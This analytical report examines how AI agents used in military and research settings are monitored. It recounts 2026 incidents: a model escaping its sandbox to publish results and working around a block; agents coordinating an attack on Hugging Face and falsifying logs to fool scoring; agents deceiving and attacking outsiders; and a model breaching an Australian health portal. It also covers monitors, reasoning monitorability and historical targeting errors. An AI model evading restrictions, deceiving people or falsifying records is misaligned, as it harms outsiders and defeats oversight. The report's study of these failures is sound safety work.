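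A second program could recheck the alarms before a person sees them. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 4 real and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the two programs make different mistakes.

False alarms are more disruptive when the software pauses the agent each time. A hundred five-minute pauses a day add up to more than eight hours of lost work.

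### Monitoring whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, its instructions were to post results only to an internal chat channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, because the benchmark's instructions were to do so. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private answers and worked around a check that had blocked it, using steps that could each look acceptable in isolation.

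OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

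A military unit could copy this procedure, though pausing would usually disrupt its work more than it disrupted a company with a research model in limited use. The evidence that the new monitor works is thin. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The model also does not always repeat its behavior in a replay, so the safeguards may not be the reason a replay has no incidents. One of the misses that OpenAI called minor was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. Such a command could be serious on a staff's planning system, even though it would only be a nuisance on a research machine.

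Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and built on it. A unit whose agent sent a plan to the wrong network would have the same problem.

### Agents that work together

A monitor that reads each agent's record separately can miss what the agents do together. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Of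 533 agents that were using a shared message board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each record were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

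The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and these agents made errors that took time to find. One agent left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A military unit that used one model both to do the work and to monitor it would face the same doubt.

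Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automatic scoring, not people. But METR could not exclude subtler cases. A complete log makes an AI agent easier to monitor than a person only if the agent cannot change the log. A unit should therefore store the log on a separate system and compare it with other machines' records of the same events.

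Impossible tasks contributed to the misbehavior. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that agents given such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible, though agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed. A commander can easily give an impossible task without knowing it, for example by ordering an agent to find a missile launcher in an area that the launcher has left. The order should allow the agent to stop and report that it has failed.

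OpenAI set the period that the investigators could cover and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a notice in the text. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

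### What the British figures measure

AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

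The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. A unit could not expect the same rate from its own agents, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It also had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

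The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI could not tell how far the agents had treated the outside world as part of a fictional exercise. The tests still show that an agent can deceive outsiders without anyone asking it to.

### How long it took people to notice

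On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. Such a monitor might have caught the actions sooner, and AISI is now adding one.

A case in Australia went unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). During this ordinary task it gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The dates below come from Information Age's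 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
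| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because it starts from 18 June, which was still the date in California.

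The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI recorded the incident. Staff found it only when the Hugging Face attack prompted them to review billions of earlier runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected it either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to write to the agency. It used a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that, according to the responsible minister, tended to attract hoaxes. If OpenAI had judged the incident to be material on 12 August, the seven-day limit in the Senate bill on military AI suppliers would have brought the email forward by about three weeks. Only a monitor running alongside the agent could have shortened the delay of several weeks before OpenAI found the breach.

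The first report was also wrong on one point. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A briefing for the minister repeated this and called the incident "low impact". On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for its handling of the case. IT-Online reports that the statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A unit that receives such a notice should treat it as provisional and ask for the underlying logs. It should also agree with its suppliers beforehand on a contact who is on duty day and night.

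### Written reasoning as evidence

In several of these cases, the agents' written reasoning was among the most useful records. OpenAI's long-running model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was working around a check. METR's investigators used the reasoning to work out why the agents had joined the attack. The agents made little effort to falsify this text, even while they were falsifying other records.

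A model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects what it does. If an agent's reasoning describes a plan to break a restriction, that is strong grounds for stopping it, but innocent-looking reasoning is weaker grounds for trusting it. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task in 100. If its reasoning reveals the misbehavior 90% of the time, a task with clean reasoning still has about a 0.1% chance of involving misbehavior. If its reasoning reveals it only half the time, the chance is about 0.5%.

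In August 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding its monitoring of written reasoning. In September it reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how much a model's reasoning reveals about misbehavior. OpenAI added that models of this class could evade its written-reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade them. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

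A better-behaved model can leave a unit with more undetected misbehavior if the monitor catches a smaller share of it. If an older model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80% of the cases, two go undetected. If a newer model misbehaves in 6 of 1,000 but the monitor catches half, three go undetected. The unit would therefore have to retest its monitor whenever the supplier changed the model.

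Some outside experts worried more about Astra's successors. They told Fortune (2026) that Astra's design, the looped transformer, could become standard. A looped transformer passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would extend this design until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

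### How far this applies to military units

None of these agents worked on a classified network, lost contact with its operators during a battle or faced an enemy falsifying its inputs. Any conclusion about military units is therefore an inference from these cases, and it is safer to rely on their organizational lessons than on their rates.

A classified network would remove some of the danger, because most of the outside targets were reachable only through the internet. Some would remain, since OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents. Outsiders helped limit the damage. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and a software maintainer refused the malicious code. No such outsider would see an agent misbehave on a secret network. The supplier might not see the alarms either, and the contract determines whether its safety software runs there at all.

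METR acknowledges that a full investigation of agent misbehavior could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. It would be harder on a classified network, because investigators would also need security clearances and enough approved computing power to read the records.

AISI could stop its agents within an hour because it controlled the machines, but a unit that had lost contact with its vehicle could not. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would take about 2,500 during a 12-hour break in contact. A software monitor would have to run on the vehicle itself, and someone would have to decide beforehand whether an alarm should stop the agent when nobody can review it. The sensitive setting above would raise about 100 false alarms a day, which could keep the vehicle stationary for much of its mission, while the strict setting would miss two faults in five.

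An enemy who tampers with inputs makes the measured rates unreliable. If the enemy found inputs that raised the false-alarm rate on sound actions from 2% to 10%, the monitor would raise about 500 alarms a day, too many for one person to review in a full shift. The enemy could also try to avoid alarms by giving the agent and the monitor the same false information. A monitor that reads only the agent's inputs might never detect this, so it needs information from another source, such as a different type of sensor or a patrol that has seen the target.

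## How deployed military agents are monitored now, by units and by suppliers

The US Army already has AI agents working on a live military network, and Army Cyber Command, which runs them, has described how people check their work. Almost all of that description comes from the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who spoke at conferences in August and October 2026. Reporters relayed his account, but none of them describes seeing these checks done.

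### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents. The task force had about 8–10 members, both soldiers and civilians, when Army cyber chief Eubank revealed it in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. Within about 45 days, the team had trained agents that copied human workflows.

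AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the task force prepares an agent. Mitchell (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, and Ceder, who covered the October conference for Military Times, add the later steps:

1. The task force gives the agent a work role that people in the cyber force also hold, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who searches individual computers for signs of an intruder).
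2. It trains the agent for that role and keeps a job qualification record, as the Army does for people.
3. The agent practices in a sandbox, a closed test environment, before it works on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.
4. It carries out a mission while a person watches.
5. When it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it goes through training again.
6. Every team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work.
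7. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

Assigning an agent a work role makes it easier to monitor because the monitor knows which actions fall outside that role. For example, a host analyst has no reason to change a firewall, so the command can deny an agent in that role permission to do so and have software flag any attempt.

The human qualification standard may leave gaps, though, because Army examiners have no reason to test people on some simple tasks that an AI agent can fail, such as counting the computers on a list. Eubank also has not said whether a retrained agent has to qualify again. Repeating the whole qualification after each retraining would be safest, and it should take much less effort than requalifying a soldier because software can run most of the tests.

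It is unclear how closely people supervise the agents between daily checks. Eubank said in August that humans were "in and on the loop", but in October he said that all work had a human in the loop. Agents search the network too fast for anyone to approve each search, so he probably means that a person reviews an agent's findings before the command acts on them.

### How much a daily check can cover

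By August the command was running 17 "agentic mission elements", along with agents that act as attackers to test the Army's defenses. By October the task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, modeled on the human teams that hunt for intruders and defend networks, and was sharing its tools with other military cyber organizations. No published figures show the task force's staff growing at the same pace.

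If checking each of the 17 elements takes one person-hour a day, the checks occupy about two people full time. With ten times as many elements, they would occupy 21 people, about twice the size of the original task force. The human teams do these checks, so the extra work would fall on the analysts whose time the agents are meant to save.

An hour may also be far too short. Ceder reports that Eubank said an agent could complete in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so at that rate an agent does about 62 days of human work each day. A one-hour check leaves just under a minute for each of those 62 days. Eubank was probably describing a favorable task, and people can check some results much faster than they can produce them. If an agent reports a malicious file, an analyst can examine that file. Confirming that the agent overlooked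 nothing takes much longer, because someone has to search the same data again.

Other software at the command has the same weakness. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an official Army story, describes NimbusAI, a tool that searches network data for threats. An officer who works on it says soldiers can now assess threats the tool has already identified instead of digging through data to find them. They therefore see less of the raw data and are less likely to notice an intruder the tool missed.

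Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents had strayed. The command limits what each agent may do and has chosen not to use commercial frontier models, the kind involved in the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, so a better record is plausible. But people can report only the cases they notice, and OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's breach of an Australian government portal. Eubank also says that people correct agents' mistakes, so the command presumably keeps some record of them. Counts of the actions checked and errors found would be much stronger evidence than his assurance.

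The command plans to loosen its restrictions gradually as agents prove reliable. This is sensible if each new permission has its own test. If an agent has searched files 3,000 times without an error, that is very little evidence of how it would behave if it could delete them. A long run without reported errors may also be partly due to complacent checkers missing them.

The task force, the human teams and the governance board all belong to Eubank's command. The board can overrule the builders, but both serve under Eubank, who has publicly committed himself to expanding the use of agents. In his account, he does not mention anyone outside the command receiving the daily findings.

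### Agents that act on the network

The Army's Project Griffin aims to let agents respond to attacks, for instance by adjusting firewalls or patching vulnerabilities, which is riskier than searching a network. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology won pilot work worth a combined $2.6 million in October.

Army officials want AI agents that can defend networks quickly. In an exercise that Breaking Defense describes, an imagined enemy used AI to keep adapting its attacks to the Army's defenses, arguably faster than human defenders could follow. If a person had to approve every response, the Army could lose the network. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said the agents would act within limits set by a human operator, or together with one, according to MeriTalk (2026).

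The Army asked bidders for an automated audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The audit trail lets a monitor see what an agent did, the kill switch lets the monitor stop it, and the undo function can repair only some of the damage. If an agent wrongly cuts off a headquarters during an attack and the connection is restored an hour later, the headquarters has still spent an hour of the attack cut off.

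A false alarm that takes up a minute of an analyst's time becomes more serious if an agent acts on it, because the agent could disconnect a working computer. Pugh said that Panoptic Junction, the Army's existing AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity about 90% of the time, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure does not measure how often the platform flags harmless activity. Eubank called it an open question whether people were ready to let agents take action.

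The same command also wants an offensive agent that would be very hard to monitor. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept into ECHOTRIBBLE, a program to develop agents that enter an enemy network, copy themselves to other machines, disable targets and then erase themselves. According to the project page, the agent must operate "with minimal human oversight", and the design calls for it to report back as little as possible because messages could reveal its presence. A monitor would have few records to read afterwards, so most checking would have to happen before launch, when operators set what the agent may attack. It is not known whether a working version exists.

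### Agents in targeting

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and Palantir and Lumbra supply technology. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It promises rigorous testing and oversight but does not say who will monitor the agents, what records will be kept or who may suspend them.

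Perez reported for MeriTalk that Agent Network's first uses include predictive targeting, and that officials want units to share a common network of agents instead of building their own. A common network would let one office compare the same agent's results across commands. That comparison would require reports of what happened after each strike, but as recently as January, Southern Command had no channel for outside reports of civilian harm.

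Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Defense Department intelligence security official who was much less confident than the announcement. The official, who was not directly involved in Agent Network, said that keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of the department's agents would be nearly impossible. This is one anonymous opinion, but the official works on security and had no apparent reason to exaggerate the problem.

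The most detailed account of checks on a targeting system outside the United States concerns Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, relies on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names, judged about 90% correct, and then let officers rely on the system's list. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm the person was male.

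According to the same officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the military measured an error rate, which many units never do, but accepted it. One sample early in the war would not have shown whether the rate rose later.

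In published guidance, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggests automating the lowest-risk defensive cyber actions first, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon, one of the center's technical chiefs, cautioned that researchers still need to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. The guidance is general and does not describe a military deployment, but Army Cyber Command's governance board has to make the same judgment.

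### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems and to do some of the monitoring itself. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

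To enforce them, OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud rather than installing them on drones or other devices in the field. It runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which flag text that appears to break a rule. It also sends engineers with security clearances to help the government and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

Cloud-only deployment helps with monitoring because the model and its software monitor run in the same place. If the enemy cuts the connection, the unit loses both, so it can't keep using the model unmonitored. But it may lose the model just when it needs it most. OpenAI also argues that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. This is true of weapons that have to work without a connection, but a drone with a working link could take instructions from a distant data center, so the contract and the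 safety software have to prevent that use.

The contract's wording is narrower than OpenAI's summary. The contract allows all lawful uses and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. As Horowitz argued, Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, so the clause may not cover some weapons that most people would call autonomous. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, which would protect against later loosening of those rules but not against gaps that already existed.

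On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The surveillance rule is harder to monitor because it depends on intent. A classifier can detect that a request concerns an American's location data, but the reason for the request may be in an order that the classifier never receives.

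### What OpenAI's staff can see and stop

The published text doesn't specify the duties of OpenAI's researchers. They probably review alarms, test the models and adjust the safety software. They can hardly approve every request from a large military organization in advance, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they do.

It also leaves open how much they can see. Classifiers have to process requests and answers, but that doesn't mean a researcher can read them. On classified networks, people normally need both a clearance and a work-related reason to see information. The Pentagon has grounds for caution, because an AI system's answers can be more sensitive than the documents they draw on. MeriTalk reports a software executive's example of a system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records, which could work out which units would be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, although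 no single document contained that assessment. A company employee who read the answer would learn something useful to an enemy.

Researchers who see only the requests that monitoring software flags can't estimate how many problems it misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged requests would help, and the Pentagon could remove names and places first. But removing those details can hide a violation. A request to rank ten "sites" by priority may be acceptable if the sites are radar stations, but a researcher couldn't tell if they were private homes.

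OpenAI has more explicit power over the software than over the Pentagon's conduct. It keeps full discretion over its safety software and can update the classifiers, so it can presumably block a type of request. The text doesn't state whether a researcher may suspend a unit's access, or whether a commander could override a block during an operation. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. That would cut off every user for what one unit did, so the company would be reluctant to do it without a serious, well-documented breach.

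Reporting a breach may also be difficult. A cleared researcher who finds one can't lawfully describe classified details to colleagues without clearance, possibly including some of the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. The published wording doesn't specify whether the researcher should tell the unit's commander, the Pentagon's inspector general or Congress. These limits make the arrangement weaker than OpenAI's description suggests.

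### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US government's classified networks since 2024. Its contract talks with the Pentagon collapsed in February 2026 over limits on how the models could be used. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company says it asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, because it did not consider current models reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it regarded this as a violation of fundamental rights.

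The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, and the public record doesn't fully explain the difference.

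In court, the Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited one case in which Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency, and another in which Anthropic said a potential operation would violate its terms, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

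On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California found that the first was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

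On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. The majority held that this law does not require the supplier to have a hostile motive; the dissenting judge disagreed. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

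A commander can't plan operations around a tool that might refuse an order, and a company that knows its model makes mistakes has good reason to object to its use where a mistake kills people. Refusals are easier to detect than wrong answers, because an operator notices a refusal immediately but may not notice a confident wrong answer until after a strike. The unit can also test for refusals beforehand by running the kinds of requests it expects to make.

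The appeals ruling could discourage suppliers from monitoring. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. OpenAI's agreement gives it more continuing influence, since it runs and updates the safety software while the Pentagon uses the model. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, but if its relationship with OpenAI worsened, that influence might support a finding of risk under the court's reasoning.

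The Iran war also showed that a supplier may have little power in practice to stop the military from using its system. The US military kept using Claude within Maven after the ban, during a six-month phase-out. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic's chief executive had ordered a halt, the administration would have used government powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Michael said in November that the department no longer used Claude for war activities.

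### Agreements with other companies

Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Much less is public about how anyone monitors them. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said xAI had accepted the same approach as OpenAI, with references to existing law and "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". He also said Anthropic had rejected this compromise. It is unclear from his description whether xAI runs its own classifiers on the Pentagon's systems or has staff review the classifiers' alarms.

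OpenAI claims that other AI companies have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. The claim is weak evidence because OpenAI competes with these companies and gives no details. It is still worth checking whether each agreement relies mainly on a usage policy, because a supplier without access to usage records depends on the customer to report its own violations.

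### Palantir staff at Central Command

Palantir has employees inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that they include former senior military officials with high-level clearances, and that their role is to keep the software working in secure environments. That is a different job from monitoring the system, which can run without interruption and still recommend the wrong building.

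A Palantir spokesperson likewise said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data it puts into Maven. They added that users often make assumptions that differ from the contract, and some staff at Central Command did expect Maven to flag outdated intelligence. An engineer working alongside them may reinforce such an assumption without claiming to check the data.

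The gap affects many people, since more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, up from just over 20,000 in May 2025 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A unit could reduce the confusion by posting a short list of what Palantir checks, what the unit checks and what nobody checks. If staff found that nobody was comparing old target records with recent satellite images, the commander could at least assign someone to do it.

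### Knowledge of the model and of the mission

Suppose an update causes a targeting tool to label some clinics as warehouses. An officer who has studied the town may know that one of the buildings is a clinic but assume a colleague entered it wrongly. The supplier knows when it updated the model and may have seen similar errors elsewhere, but it doesn't know what the building is. Neither can easily connect the error to the update unless the officer's correction reaches the supplier along with the model version.

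Embedded supplier staff are well placed to make that connection, and the retired officers among them may understand the mission better than a researcher at headquarters would. But they can make it only if the unit shows them its corrections and finding such errors is part of their job. Otherwise, the unit may record the error as a data-entry mistake, and the engineer may record only that the system had no outages that day.

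Units and suppliers also have reasons not to monitor too closely. A unit may want to keep a tool that saves it months of work, and its commander may have promised results. A supplier may lose sales if it reports a serious fault in its own model, and reporting misuse means accusing its customer. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies have reason to fear that an objection will affect more than a single contract. A supplier's reputation may suffer badly if the public learns that it ignored a problem, which gives it a reason to monitor, but secrecy makes the public less likely to find out.

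Army Cyber Command builds, trains, uses and checks its own agents, so it has much of the knowledge that a unit and a supplier would otherwise have to share. It also has the conflicts of interest of both. An outside reviewer could start from the records of its daily checks.

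## Investigations of fatal errors: Patriot, Vincennes and Minab

Army Cyber Command has published no count of its agents' errors. Fatal errors have a fuller public record, because investigators reconstruct what the machine displayed, what its users believed and who could have intervened. Three American cases are documented in enough detail to ask whether an embedded monitor would have helped. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

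Only the staff who planned the Minab strike used modern AI. The Vincennes and the Patriots ran older automation that followed rules engineers wrote by hand, but these systems are still worth comparing with AI. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated air defenses as the closest earlier technology to AI targeting, since they can complete an attack without a person, though only within limits that people set in advance.

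### The Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus climbed along a commercial route toward Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship's missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation that summer, found from the recorded data that the aircraft had climbed continuously, stayed in its airway and transmitted a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship.

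The confusion probably began when the operator checking the aircraft's identification code left his equipment set to the range of the airport after the plane had moved on. He apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft there and reported an F-14. A colleague calling out the altitude then seems to have interpreted the numbers to fit that report. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought stress and fixation on the task may have played a major part.

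The displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small one and compare two readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The airliner reached about 13,500 feet in a little over seven minutes, so readings taken 30 seconds apart would have differed by roughly 900 feet. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, which was long enough for a person with no other task to compare readings several times.

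Other people came close to catching the error. An officer in the control room warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. A sailor searched the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but he did not challenge the Vincennes before it fired.

To prevent the shot, a monitor would have had to be in the control room, with a separate altitude display and a direct line to the captain. A monitor reporting to an office ashore would have read the tapes weeks later. Even in the room, a monitor listening to the crew's voice circuit would have heard the same false reports of a descent that convinced the others. As with the two-person crews in the laboratory, a second person helps much more if they read the raw numbers before hearing anyone's interpretation.

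A monitor who followed training on the Vincennes could have counted how often crews misread altitude in exercises and asked for a better display before the ship shot down the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the display afterward.

### The Patriots: a wrong label, trusted

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software uses features such as speed and flight path to classify whatever the radar tracks. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself.

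On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew fired and killed both airmen. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and hit its radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

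British investigators reported in 2004 that the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the equipment identifying the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked other units' picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

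The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. Its task force judged the defense against Iraqi missiles a substantial success but described three shortfalls. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air defense units shared too little information about what was flying. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were fighting.

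The task force counted nine enemy missile attacks and 41,000 coalition sorties, or about 4,500 friendly flights per attack. Software that mislabeled one flight in 10,000 would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. Dozens of Patriot units were watching the same aircraft, which created many more chances for a mistake. Operators who had trained mainly for missile attacks had little reason to expect this ratio.

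The identification problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This is the most useful finding for monitoring because it means people had detected the fault years before it contributed to any deaths. An embedded monitor on the night would have had the same minute to decide as the crew, and would probably have seen the same screen. In the months before, a monitor could have told every battery how often friendly aircraft appeared as threats, but preventing the deaths would also have required a superior who could pay for a repair or forbid automatic fire. The task force wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training.

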